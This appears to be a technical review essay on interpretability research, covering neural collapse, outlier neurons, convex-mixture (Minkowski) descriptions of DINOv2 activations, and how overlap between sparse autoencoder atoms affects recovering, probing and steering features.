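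*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that neural collapse did not carry over to test images for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. In several settings, greater collapse on the training images was associated with worse performance on test images or new tasks. A layer that encodes only the class of each image has little information for other tasks. DINOv2's activations support classification, segmentation and depth estimation, so a single task is unlikely to dominate them in this way.

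Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a specific task, is a less extreme example. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on five tasks that each have two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive. They looked for outlier dimensions, which are neurons whose variance is at least five times the average. They then tried to do each task with only the highest-variance neuron, choosing one answer if its value was above a threshold and the other if it was below.

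| Model | Average accuracy, whole model | Average accuracy, one neuron |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9% | 79.7% |
| ALBERT | 85.4% | 80.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 80.1% | 74.7% |
| BERT | 83.6% | 69.4% |
| RoBERTa | 88.2% | 71.2% |

In GPT-2, one neuron was almost as accurate as the whole model, but this was not true in BERT or RoBERTa. Some of the small losses in accuracy mean little because the whole model also did poorly. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-2's accuracy fell from 61.6% with the whole model to 59.7% with one neuron, but guessing would give about 50%.

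Several individual neurons could do the same task well, so the results don't show that each task occupies only one neuron. One would expect this if fine-tuning created a task direction with weight on many neurons. On a task about whether a sentence answers a question, using only BERT's highest-variance neuron lost 23% of the model's accuracy, while using only its fifth-highest lost less than 1%. Accuracy was still generally higher for neurons with more variance.

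Some of these outliers existed before fine-tuning. In GPT-2, the three neurons with the most variance before fine-tuning remained the top three afterwards. Rudman and colleagues conclude that some models adapt existing outliers to store what they learn about a task. Applying the threshold rule before fine-tuning would show how much of this information the outliers already held. Their result is compatible with that of Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, who tested models on facts they had not been fine-tuned on, because a high-variance direction may hold little knowledge about a task and training on the task can add it.

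*Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (2023) describes a related effect in a model's weights. When fine-tuning was restricted to a small subspace suited to the task, a few weights in each layer changed far more than the others. These large changes disappeared when fine-tuning was restricted to a random subspace, so they depended on the task subspace and not just on the restriction.

### Evidence from other models

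Nobody seems to have published a replication of the task-subspace result on another model since Fel and colleagues reported it in October 2025. In the closest work on several vision models, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on patches from DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP. They tested whether standard measures of a dictionary predict how easy its latents are to interpret, not whether the task-subspace result holds.

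They used a language model to judge interpretability. The model read captions of image patches along with each latent's activity on them, and wrote an explanation of what the latent responds to. It then predicted the latent's activity on other images from the explanation alone, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. The dictionary's coherence did not correlate with this score, and the standard measures did not correlate with one another either. High cosines among the border atoms are therefore not evidence that each atom has a clear meaning, and researchers would have to test the labels for these families separately.

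Fel and colleagues have released their dictionary, so researchers could run the random-probe control without training a new SAE. To learn whether tasks shape these subspaces, researchers could repeat the analysis on the original DINOv2 and a copy fine-tuned for depth estimation. They would train an SAE and a depth probe on each model, then compare both depth probes with random probes. If the depth atoms stood out only after fine-tuning, training on the task would be the likely cause. If they stood out equally in both models, DINOv2 would already have learned the subspace from unlabelled images.

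## Convex mixtures as an alternative description

Fel and colleagues propose an alternative description in which each DINOv2 activation is a sum of a few parts, and each part is a weighted average of landmark points called archetypes. For example, the activation for a patch of rabbit fur might combine a position close to "rabbit" among animals, one close to "brown" among colours and one close to "fluffy" among textures.

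An activation can always move further along a "rabbit" direction, but the weight on a "rabbit" landmark can't exceed 1, and the concept is the region around that landmark. The idea follows the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors, who described concepts as convex regions, meaning that anything between two examples of a concept is also an example.

### Adding regions together

The convex hull of a set of points contains all their weighted averages, as in the constraint on the SAE's atoms. The Minkowski sum of two sets, written ⊕, contains every point made by adding a point from one set to a point from the other.

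Suppose the landmarks "left" and "right" are at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and "dark" and "light" are at (0, 0) and (0, 2). The convex hull of each pair is a line segment, one horizontal and one vertical, and the Minkowski sum of the two segments is a rectangle 4 wide and 2 high. A patch that is three-quarters left and one-quarter right contributes (1, 0). If the patch is also one-quarter dark and three-quarters light, that adds (0, 1.5), so the activation is (1, 1.5).

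The Minkowski representation hypothesis divides a large dictionary of archetypes into m groups called tiles. Let Pᵢ be the convex hull of tile i. There are two conditions:

- (i) The layer's activation space is P₁ ⊕ P₂ ⊕ … ⊕ Pₘ.
- (ii) Each activation is x = Σ zᵢAᵢ, where Aᵢ holds the archetypes of tile i and the weights in zᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. The sum runs over far fewer than m tiles.

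Every tile contributes to every activation under condition (i), but only a few do under condition (ii). The two conditions are compatible if each tile contains the origin, because an inactive tile can then contribute zero. Fel and colleagues instead allow different inputs to select different tiles, which makes the activation space a union of several Minkowski sums. A Minkowski sum of convex hulls is convex, so it contains the line segment between any two of its points, but a union of these sums may not contain every such segment.

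### The argument from attention

The main theoretical argument concerns attention. For each token, an attention head scores all the tokens in the image, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head outputs the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors, which lies in their convex hull. The layer then multiplies each head's output by a matrix and adds the results. The multiplication transforms the value vectors but leaves the weights unchanged, so each result still lies in a convex hull. The base version of DINOv2 has 12 heads, so the attention output lies in a Minkowski sum of 12 convex hulls.

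Fel and colleagues also prove that the outputs fill the sum if each head can produce any set of weights. DINOv2 doesn't meet this condition, because each head compares tokens using 64 numbers, too few to set 261 weights freely. For DINOv2, the proof therefore shows only that the outputs lie somewhere inside the sum. This is a weak constraint, since any bounded set lies inside some convex hull.

A more serious gap is that the value vectors come from the image itself, so each image has its own landmarks, whereas the hypothesis requires one set of archetypes for the whole layer. If the value vectors were already sums of mixtures of shared archetypes, averaging them would preserve that structure. But attention would then only pass the archetypes on, and their origin would still need an explanation.

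The argument also leaves out much of the transformer block. The residual connection adds the attention output to the block's input, which need not be a mixture of archetypes. The MLP then applies a non-linear function to thousands of neurons, which can bend straight edges and flat faces. Fel and colleagues do acknowledge a difficulty with layer normalisation, which rescales each token by a different amount. It places tokens on a curved surface because it gives them all the same variance across their coordinates before a fixed rescaling. The midpoint of two points on that surface lies beneath it, so activations directly after this step cannot form a convex set.

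DINOv2's training is another possible source of landmarks. The model learns to match a second network's scores for 128,000 learned prototypes, with one set for whole images and another for hidden patches. However, the activations pass through a small non-linear network before they are scored against the prototypes, so a mixture of prototypes need not correspond to a mixture in activation space.

### The tokens of one image

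Fel and colleagues also analysed the patch tokens of single images, which gives evidence that does not depend on an SAE. They found the three directions in which an image's tokens vary most and displayed each token's position along them as amounts of red, green and blue. The colours change smoothly across the image, often with transitions at the edges of objects. A few directions account for most of the variance, so the tokens of one image lie close to a low-dimensional set. When the researchers processed five photographs of snow leopards together, the leopards had matching colours, which suggests that the arrangement carries over between images.

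The similar positions of neighbouring patches do not seem to explain the smoothness. Position, which the late layers compress to two dimensions, mostly matched the third to fifth directions rather than the strongest ones. The map of a rabbit photograph also remained smooth after the researchers removed the whole subspace from which their classifier read position.

This rules out average position as the only cause, at least in the examples shown, but sparse features could produce the same maps. If the patches of an image use 20 atoms in total, they span at most 20 dimensions. Neighbouring patches usually show the same object, so they would use the same atoms in similar amounts.

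### Paths between tokens

In another test, Fel and colleagues followed a straight line from one token to another and measured the distance to the nearest real token along the way. The line quickly left the data, while a path through a chain of neighbouring tokens stayed close to the data throughout. They interpret this as support for condition (i), arguing that a token moves through a Minkowski sum in small steps along the faces of its parts.

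Taken literally, condition (i) implies the opposite, because the straight line should stay inside a single Minkowski sum. The result is compatible with a union of such sums, or with data that occupy only part of one sum, but in either case it doesn't support the claim that activations fill a convex region.

The linear hypothesis also predicts this result. If two tokens each use eight atoms and share none, the point halfway between them uses 16, twice the usual number. A path that fades one atom out as another fades in would keep the number near eight. The comparison also favours the chain of neighbours by construction, since that path returns to a real token at every step. The chain's success does show that neighbouring tokens are close enough for small steps to connect distant ones.

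### Ten archetypes per image

Archetypal analysis, a method from 1994, rebuilds each data point as a weighted average of a few archetypes, which must themselves be weighted averages of the data. With about ten archetypes per image, it rebuilt the tokens with less error than the SAE did. Fel and colleagues find this notable because archetypal analysis is much more constrained. Its coefficients must add up to 1, and no reconstruction can leave the convex hull of the image's tokens.

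But the archetypes are fitted to each image separately, while the SAE must use the same 32,000 atoms for every image. Ten archetypes for each of the 1.4 million training images would total 14 million. Both methods use a similar number of coefficients per token (nine free weights for the archetypes and eight active coefficients for the SAE), so the archetypes' main advantage is that they are fitted to each image.

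Ten points also span at most nine dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the nine-dimensional flat surface that fits an image's tokens with the smallest squared error, so ten archetypes cannot fit them better than nine components and a mean. The archetypes' success therefore adds little to the finding that the tokens of one image are low-dimensional. Comparing the two methods on the same image would test the convex part of the hypothesis by showing how much accuracy the archetypes lose. A fair comparison with the SAE would use a single set of archetypes for all images and test it on new ones.

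In the closest published comparison of that kind, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained several types of dictionary on activations from the language model Llama 3.1 8B. SpaDE, which rebuilds activations as weighted averages of shared landmarks, explained about 62% of the variance, while all the SAEs with ordinary atoms explained at least 84%.

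Shared landmarks are poorly suited to activations that are sums of parts when a single set of weights must add up to 1. Suppose an activation is the sum of a part for the day of the week and a part for the hour. Each landmark must then represent one combination, such as Wednesday at three o'clock, so covering them all takes 7 × 24 = 168 landmarks. With separate weights for days and hours, 31 would be enough. Bhalla and colleagues prove that landmarks covering the combined set generally lie well away from the shapes of the separate parts, and conclude that recovering the parts requires groups of weights that each add up to 1. The Minkowski hypothesis has such groups, but archetypal analysis has only one, so the test on DINOv2 leaves out the hypothesis's distinguishing feature, the sum of several tiles.

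Fel and colleagues looked for the groups in the coefficients of the archetypal analysis. After they clustered the archetypes, the co-activation table showed bright blocks along its diagonal, meaning that some archetypes tend to be active together. Sorting a table by cluster can make even weak structure look like blocks, so it would help to see the same procedure applied to shuffled coefficients. Image content could also produce blocks, because patches of lawn mix one set of archetypes and patches of sky another. The SAE's own co-activation table showed no dominant groups.

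### Several decompositions of one shape

Even if activations did form a Minkowski sum, its parts might be impossible to recover from the activations alone. Fel and colleagues illustrate this with a rectangle. In the example above, replacing the horizontal segment of length 4 with two horizontal segments of lengths 1 and 3, or 2 and 2, gives the same rectangle, and there are infinitely many such splits.

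These splits are fairly harmless because the horizontal pieces all point the same way and can be merged again. A regular hexagon is more ambiguous. It is the Minkowski sum of three segments at 60° to each other, but also of two triangles pointing in opposite directions. One researcher could therefore report three scales with two ends each, another could report two categories with three members each, and both would describe the shape exactly.

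The archetypes' positions are also uncertain. Adding a vector to every archetype in one tile and subtracting it from every archetype in another leaves the sum unchanged. If both tiles are always active, the activations therefore show how the archetypes within a tile differ but not where each one is.

Not every shape is this ambiguous. Fel and colleagues' proof assumes that removing any smaller convex shape from a Minkowski sum leaves another convex shape, which is not always true. A triangle, for example, splits only into smaller triangles with the same orientation. If all the tiles were triangles in independent planes, one could only shift them, cut them into smaller copies or combine them. The serious ambiguity arises when tiles share dimensions, as the three segments of the hexagon do. Some sharing is unavoidable when there are more features than dimensions.

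Fel and colleagues suggest using information from inside the network, such as attention weights and the activations of earlier layers. Attention weights would give each head's mixture directly, but the gaps in the attention argument would remain.

### Curved features and the atoms that cover them

Bhalla and colleagues generalise the hypothesis by replacing convex hulls with manifolds (smooth curves or surfaces). An activation is then a sum of points from a few manifolds. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, this reduces to the linear hypothesis, with one direction per feature.

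The researchers found candidate manifolds in Llama by varying one quantity in a fixed sentence, such as the temperature in "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside". Days of the week formed a circle, years a helix and colours a bowl-shaped surface. Moving activations along these shapes changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the model uses the shapes. But sentences that differ in only one quantity are likely to produce a low-dimensional shape, and the researchers chose quantities that vary continuously. The results therefore can't be used to estimate what share of all features are curved.

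An SAE can represent such a shape in three ways:

| Regime | How the atoms cover the shape | How the latents fire |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | A few atoms span the whole shape | Together, on every point |
| Shattering | Each atom covers its own small region | Rarely together |
| Dilution | Many overlapping atoms cover each region | Some together, some apart |

Bhalla and colleagues built 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, and summed them four at a time in a 128-dimensional space. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on these sums and varied the number of active latents from 3 to 25. With too few active, unrelated shapes shared latents, and with too many, redundant latents covered each shape. They report that the SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents. This is surprisingly low, because four of these shapes together occupy about ten dimensions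 on average. The clearest groups of latents appeared with 8 to 16 active, which is closer to what one would expect.

On Llama, as the most useful atoms for each manifold were added one at a time, the variance explained kept rising well after the number of atoms exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, which indicates dilution. Non-negative coefficients account for a little of the excess, because they limit two atoms to a wedge of a plane, so a circle around the origin needs at least three. Most of the excess must have another cause. On the manifold of calendar years, some latents followed the last digit and fired for one year in every ten, while others followed the decade.

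Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping the latents for colours, days and temperature. Cosine similarity between atoms was among those that failed to recover the groups. One of the two that worked best was an Ising model, borrowed from physics, which estimates how strongly any two latents fire together or exclude each other after accounting for the other latents. It finds shattered shapes through the exclusions. The comparison involved only nine latents, three for each manifold, but the Ising model also found a group that nobody had looked for, which tracks measurement uncertainty in scientific text.

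Curved features may also explain some of the instability between SAEs. Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs and found that individual atoms matched poorly, but the SAEs' patterns of activity agreed closely on points from the same manifold. Different sets of atoms can cover the same circle equally well. This could partly explain the low stability of the TopK dictionaries for DINOv2, though nobody has tested it on them.

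### Triangles from prediction

The strongest evidence for sums of convex shapes comes from small language models. Suppose a hidden process with three states generates a text. A model that predicts the next token well has to track how likely each state is. These probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1, so they define a point in a triangle. This explanation does not involve averaging in attention.

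In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five hidden processes, three of them of this kind, into a single stream of tokens. Nothing in the tokens revealed that there were five. A network tracking every combination of states would need 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately takes two per process, or ten in total. In a trained transformer with 120 dimensions, about ten accounted for 95% of the variance, compared with the 135 expected if it had tracked the combinations. The network represented the processes in orthogonal subspaces. When the processes depended on one another, so that separate tracking lost information, the network still learned the separate version first and added dimensions later. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the result to two agents that respond to each other, and reports that trained transformers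 have separate linear representations of each agent.

In these networks, activations are sums of mixtures, with a separate group of weights for each process, but the mixtures do not fill their triangles because the probabilities that occur form a fractal pattern. This supports the coding in condition (ii) more than the claim in condition (i) that activations fill the sum. Orthogonality holds between groups but not within them, since the directions from a triangle's centre to its three corners cannot all be at right angles to one another.

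Evidence from a large model is weaker. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) clustered the atoms of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B and found 13 groups whose activity fitted a triangle or a tetrahedron. Latents that each cover one region of a shape can produce such a fit without encoding a mixture, so Levinson tested whether the mixture weights predicted the next token better than the best single latent in the group. Five of the 13 groups passed this test in at least one of two samples, one taken near the shape's corners and the other from its interior. According to the text and the results table, none of three random control groups passed, but according to the table's caption, one did.

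The test is lenient because it compares a single latent with a set of weights drawn from the whole group. Two or three ordinary latents together might predict just as well as the weights. Including all the group's latents as separate predictors would show whether the mixture adds anything.

### Mixtures as grouped sparse codes

An activation that meets condition (ii) has the form a = zD, with archetypes as atoms. Its code can also be sparse, because by Carathéodory's theorem any point in a p-dimensional convex hull of archetypes is a weighted average of at most p + 1 of them. Three active two-dimensional tiles therefore need at most nine non-zero coefficients in total, however many archetypes they contain. Of the three conditions in the linear hypothesis, only near-orthogonality may fail, because archetypes in the same tile may lie close together.

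The linear description can also be translated into the convex one. If a feature's coefficient ranges from 0 to some maximum, its possible contributions form a line segment starting at the origin. A sparse code with bounded coefficients is then a Minkowski sum of segments, one per feature, and most features contribute zero for any given token. Real activations are bounded, so the linear hypothesis is a special case in which each tile has two archetypes and one of them is zero.

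The evidence so far does not require replacing sparse directions. Fel and colleagues call their proposal a working hypothesis that refines the linear hypothesis, and they decline to say that their results contradict the linear hypothesis. Their proposal adds a constraint on groups of archetypes. In a tile, a larger weight on one archetype means less weight on the others, whereas an ordinary SAE lets each coefficient vary freely.

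That claim could be tested on DINOv2 by using the Ising method to find groups of latents and checking whether a suitably weighted sum of each group's coefficients stays constant whenever the group is active. One could also train two dictionaries with the same number of atoms and active coefficients, requiring the coefficients within each group to add up to 1 in only one of them. If the constrained dictionary reconstructed new images as well as the unconstrained one, the groups would capture a regularity that a list of independent directions leaves out.

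## Consequences for recovering, probing and steering features

Even if we knew every atom that DINOv2 uses, overlap between atoms could make it impossible to work out which of them produced a given activation. For example, with the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), the activation (2, 1) is twice the first plus the second, but it is also the first plus 1.41 times the third. Both codes use two atoms and fit perfectly, so we can't tell from the activation which one produced it.

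### When a sparse code is unique

A classical guarantee, which also underlies Hu and colleagues' score q*, rules out such ties when the overlaps are small. If a code has fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 non-zero entries, where μ is the mutual coherence, it is the unique sparsest code for its activation. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, give a proof that comes down to a short argument. Suppose two different codes with at most K non-zero entries each produce the same activation. Their difference s has at most 2K non-zero entries, and sD = 0. Let sᵢ be its largest entry in absolute value. Taking the inner product of sD with Dᵢ gives

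sᵢ = −Σ sⱼ(Dᵢ · Dⱼ).

The sum has at most 2K − 1 terms, none larger than μ|sᵢ|, so (2K − 1)μ must be at least 1 for a second code to exist. But (2K − 1)μ is less than 1 when K is below (1 + 1/μ)/2, so there can be no second code in that case.

| Dictionary | Mutual coherence | Active atoms guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Best computed frame at DINOv2's size | 0.0659 | 8 |
| Random directions at the same size | about 0.21 | 2 |
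| Three colour arrows | 0.5 | 1 |
| Exact duplicates or opposites | 1 | 0 |

When a dictionary contains near-duplicates, recovery is guaranteed in theory for one active atom, but in practice not even for one. Two atoms with a cosine of 0.99 differ by a vector of length 0.14. The DINOv2 SAE misses up to 12% of the variance, an error of up to about 0.35 for an activation of typical length 1, so the quality of the fit cannot be used to tell which of the two atoms is present. The SAE also uses eight atoms on an average token. Only the ideal frame guarantees recovery of that many, and the Welch bound implies that no dictionary of this size could guarantee more than 14.

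The guarantee is sufficient but not necessary, and often far too pessimistic. Any 768 random directions in 768 dimensions are linearly independent, so two different codes with up to 384 active atoms each cannot produce the same activation. The coherence bound guarantees this only for codes with up to two active atoms, because it covers the worst case, in which all the overlaps are as large as possible and add up.

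Exact uniqueness is of little use if a tiny error in the activation can change the answer. The condition of Peng and colleagues guards against this with a lower limit on the length of zD. Restricted isometry adds an upper limit and requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖zD‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most a given number of non-zero entries. If it holds for 16 entries with δ well below 1, two different codes with eight active atoms each always produce clearly different activations. For a typical group of 16 random directions in 768 dimensions, ‖zD‖² lies between about 0.73 and 1.31 times ‖z‖², which is comfortable. Shi and colleagues note that coherence can guarantee a number of active atoms only of the order of the square root of the width, while restricted isometry can cover many more.

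However, the condition must hold for every group, and 32,000 atoms form more than 10⁵⁸ groups of 16, too many to check. A single pair with a cosine of 0.95 forces δ to be at least 0.95, so this guarantee too fails when there are near-duplicates.

### Opposite atoms do less harm than duplicates

Both guarantees allow negative coefficients, so they overstate the problem with opposite atoms. If d and −d are both atoms, a coefficient of 1 on d gives the same activation as −1 on −d. Most SAEs allow only non-negative coefficients, which rules out the second code. Adding the same amount to both coefficients would also leave the activation unchanged, but that code would have an extra active atom. A dictionary with both directions of 768 orthogonal axes therefore has exactly one sparsest non-negative code for every activation, even though its mutual coherence is 1.

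Restricting coefficients to be non-negative also helps with the colour arrows. Red plus green gives the same point as −1 times blue, so a signed code could represent a mixture of two colours with one atom. Under the restriction, every mixture of up to two colours has a unique code.

Near-duplicate atoms remain a problem because replacing an atom with one at a cosine of 0.95 moves the activation by only 0.32 per unit of coefficient. Replacing it with one at −0.95 moves the activation by 1.97, so anyone using coherence to judge a non-negative SAE should report positive and negative cosines separately.

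### Training SAEs on data with overlapping atoms

These guarantees assume a known dictionary and an unlimited search for the sparsest code. An SAE has to learn the dictionary, and it computes each code in a single step. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how overlap affects this process. They built a "teacher" dictionary of 1,024 atoms in 256 dimensions by mixing each atom's own random direction with one direction shared by all atoms. A parameter ρ sets the expected cosine between any two atoms. They then trained SAEs on activations that each combined 16 atoms.

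All the SAEs did reasonably well at ρ = 0. At ρ = 0.9, 97.7% of the latents in a TopK SAE with 16 active latents never fired (were "dead"), partly because the codes become unstable. With 16 atoms at pairwise cosines of 0.9, an error in the activation can change the best-fitting coefficients by about 3.2 times its length, compared with about 1.3 times for random directions. TopK training also updates mainly the latents it selects, so if all the atoms are similar, a few latents selected early can keep being selected.

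Chaudhry and colleagues propose the AEN-SAE, which replaces the fixed number of active latents with two penalties, one on the size of the coefficients and one on their squares:

| Data | Active latents | Dead, TopK | Dead, AEN-SAE | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, AEN-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, ρ = 0.9 | about 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 47.0% | 50.7% |
| Synthetic, ρ = 0.9 | about 32 | 96.5% | 41.0% | 54.7% | 66.5% |
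| Pythia 70M | about 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 76.0% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 50.5% | 19.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 65.6% | 46.9% |

On the synthetic data, the AEN-SAE keeps more latents alive and reconstructs better. On the language models it reconstructs worse, and much worse on Llama. Having fewer dead latents also does not show that it found more features, because the penalty on squared coefficients favors keeping duplicate atoms active together. Splitting a coefficient of 1 equally between two duplicates halves the sum of squares.

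The synthetic test is also extreme. Even in GPT-2's most uneven layer, the strongest shared direction adds only about 0.07 to the cosine of a typical pair, far below the 0.9 in the synthetic test. The researchers trained every SAE without the extra loss that normally revives dead latents. The experiment shows that strong overlap can make a basic TopK SAE fail badly, but the DINOv2 dictionary probably has too little overlap to cause such a severe failure.

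### Stable atoms with unstable codes

SAEs trained with different seeds often learn different atoms. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proves that for some dictionaries, even two encoders that share the same atoms can activate different latents while reconstructing the data equally well. The three atoms at the start of this section show how this can happen.

The paper therefore weakens restricted isometry so that it applies only to combinations of atoms that the data produce. Two SAEs that meet this condition must have nearly the same atoms and codes, apart from order and sign, if both reconstruct well and the data contain varied enough combinations. To estimate the overlap, the researchers take the latents with the largest initial readings on a token, twice as many as the SAE will keep. They sum each atom's squared cosines with the others in this group, then average the sums. Their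 iSAE model uses this average as a training penalty.

On DINOv2, with 4,096 atoms and 40 active, they compared four SAEs:

| SAE | Squared error | Overlap in the group | Agreement of active latents | Agreement of atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.217 | 0.163 | 0.519 | 0.836 |
| AbsTopK (signed coefficients) | 0.235 | 0.159 | 0.524 | 0.862 |
| iSAE (signed, with penalty) | 0.237 | 0.130 | 0.585 | 0.846 |
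| iSAE-ME (also a five-step encoder) | 0.191 | 0.137 | 0.356 | 0.807 |

The last two columns compare SAEs trained with different seeds. Agreement of active latents is the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either. A value of 0.519 means about 27 of the 40 active latents match, and 0.585 means about 30.

No model did best on everything. The penalty made the codes more consistent on DINOv2, but on Pythia-160M it reduced their agreement from 0.631 to 0.526. The five-step encoder had the lowest error but the least consistent codes, although on synthetic data with random atoms its codes were almost identical across seeds. The researchers attribute the difference to optimisation, but real activations may also lack a single sparse code for an SAE to find.

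The overlap column is a useful measurement of DINOv2 itself. Its expected value for 80 random directions in 768 dimensions is 79/768, or 0.103. The TopK value of 0.163 corresponds to a root-mean-square cosine of 0.045, compared with 0.036 for random directions. On average, then, atoms that are candidates to explain the same token overlap only moderately more than random ones. The excess could still be serious if it is concentrated in a few pairs, since three pairs with a cosine of 0.9 among otherwise random atoms would produce about the same value.

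### Choosing atoms one at a time

One response to overlap is to accept it and use a better encoder. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) builds an SAE around an older algorithm, matching pursuit. The encoder finds the atom with the largest inner product with the activation, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder.

Suppose the atoms are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the activation is (1, 0). The activation's dot products with the atoms are 1 and 0.8, so the second atom falsely appears strongly active. Matching pursuit selects the first atom with a coefficient of 1, which leaves a remainder of zero, so it doesn't select the second.

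On DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and ViT, matching pursuit SAEs (MP-SAEs) explained more variance than standard SAEs at comparable sparsity. Each further step of an MP-SAE also lowers its reconstruction error or leaves it unchanged, so users can choose the number of active atoms after training. A TopK SAE's error can rise when it uses more latents than it did in training.

The Babel function extends mutual coherence, a measure of overlap between pairs of atoms, to groups. It is the largest sum of absolute cosines between one atom and r others. By this measure, whole MP-SAE dictionaries overlapped more than standard ones, but the sets of atoms active together overlapped less. A coherent dictionary can therefore still produce well-separated codes. Part of this result comes from the algorithm, because after each subtraction the remainder is orthogonal to the atom just chosen, which makes the encoder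 less likely to pick a similar atom next. The result is therefore weak evidence that DINOv2 itself arranges features this way.

A synthetic test used 20 known features in a two-level hierarchy, with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. Children of the same parent overlapped but were orthogonal to the parents. Standard ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed parent directions into the children's atoms. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries to encourage a hierarchy, kept the levels separate but distorted the angles between siblings. MP-SAE recovered both the separation between levels and the overlap between siblings when that overlap was low or moderate, but failed when it was high.

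This approach adds computation rather than reconstruction error, because the encoder has to search the dictionary again at every step. It is also greedy, so it can miss an exact code. For the activation (2, 1) and the three atoms at the start of this section, it first takes the diagonal atom, whose reading is 2.12, and then half of (1, 0). That leaves an error of length 0.5, even though two different pairs of atoms would reconstruct the activation exactly. Each coefficient also depends on the atoms chosen before it, so it cannot be read by projecting the activation onto a single direction.

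### Penalising overlap in training

The opposite response is to push the atoms apart. Miller and colleagues add λ times the sum of squared cosines between atoms to the training loss. Their reason is that increasing latent i by δ changes the reading of every other atom j by δ(Dᵢ · Dⱼ). They prove a bound on how far the model's output can then differ from that of an ideal intervention that changes feature i alone. The part of the bound that comes from the intervention grows with

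δ² Σ(Dᵢ · Dⱼ)².

They tested the penalty on an SAE with 65,536 latents, 20 of them active, placed after layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. They then fine-tuned the language model to work with all its information passing through the SAE. On school-level maths problems, they switched off the latent for one male first name and switched on the latent for another. With 12 names and 30 problems, this gave 3,960 tests.

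The new name appeared in 62.2% of answers without the penalty and 74.9% with the strongest penalty. Accuracy on the problems did not change significantly. In one case, replacing the latent for "Mike" with one for aquariums made the model write about "Aquaman" and still reach the right answer. But the arithmetic doesn't depend on the name, so a correct answer is only weak evidence that other features stayed intact. Measures of how much else changed improved only slightly. The share of the original answer that was preserved in order rose from 76.3% to 77.3% with the strongest penalty, but was lower than 76.3% with both weaker ones.

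With the strongest penalty, the SAE also used about a third fewer latents. The iSAE experiments show the effect on reconstruction more clearly. Adding the overlap penalty to a signed SAE raised the squared error by only about 1% on both DINOv2 and Pythia-160M. That penalty covers only atoms likely to compete on the same token, so penalising the whole dictionary could raise the error more.

A penalty cannot make such a dictionary orthogonal. With 65,536 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, the squared cosines between one atom and all the others add up to at least 27.4 on average, compared with 28.4 for random directions, so nearly all the benefit must come from removing overlap beyond the random level. There is much more of this overlap to remove in GPT-2's most uneven layer, where the sum is at least 157, compared with 32 for random directions.

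### Whether orthogonality can hide real structure

If a network's own features overlap, an orthogonality penalty can make an SAE learn the wrong dictionary. Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the SAE learns the orthogonal atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1). It can still reconstruct every activation, so reconstruction error doesn't expose the problem. But the second feature now activates both latents, so the first latent no longer represents a single feature. The only visible sign of this is an extra active latent.

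*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* reports synthetic results that suggest this happens. In one dataset, where the true atoms came from a mixture of clusters, a signed SAE had an overlap score of 0.229 without the penalty and 0.095 with it. The lower score is slightly below the level expected for random directions, and the penalty raised the reconstruction error from 0.303 to 0.319. A version with the same penalty and a five-step encoder had a much lower error, 0.040, and an overlap of 0.230. The true dictionary therefore probably has an overlap near 0.23, which the combination of the ordinary encoder and the penalty underestimated. Yet the penalty made atoms and codes agree better across seeds, so agreement between SAEs does not show that they are right.

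Penalising squared cosines between atoms should help when their overlap is an artefact. Absorption, for example, adds the "starts with S" direction to the atom for "short", which the penalty discourages. But the penalty is as large for opposite atoms as for duplicates, so in a non-negative SAE it also discourages pairs such as the atoms for white and black shirts, which do little harm. Using signed coefficients, or penalising only positive cosines, would avoid this.

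A dictionary trained with such a penalty is therefore not evidence that the network's features are orthogonal. The penalty may still be worthwhile for steering, especially if the language model is fine-tuned to fit the new atoms, as in Miller and colleagues' experiment.

### Linear probes

A linear probe can get a low score on a feature that the network stores well. In the smallest case of superposition, two features share one neuron with opposite signs. Shi and colleagues show that a linear readout then explains at most half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A readout with a ReLU explains about 95% when each feature is present 5% of the time.

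The measure of success matters even more in a large dictionary. Suppose 32,000 features have random directions in 768 dimensions, and eight are active at strength 1 on each token. The dot product of the activation with a feature's own direction is 1 when the feature is active and 0 when it is not, plus noise of about 0.1. A threshold at 0.5 would give about one false alarm for every 500 correct detections. But a bound from Shi and colleagues implies that linear readouts explain at most 768/32,000, or 2.4%, of the features' variance on average, because each feature is rarely active but the noise is present on every token. A researcher who measured only explained variance would wrongly conclude that the features were missing.

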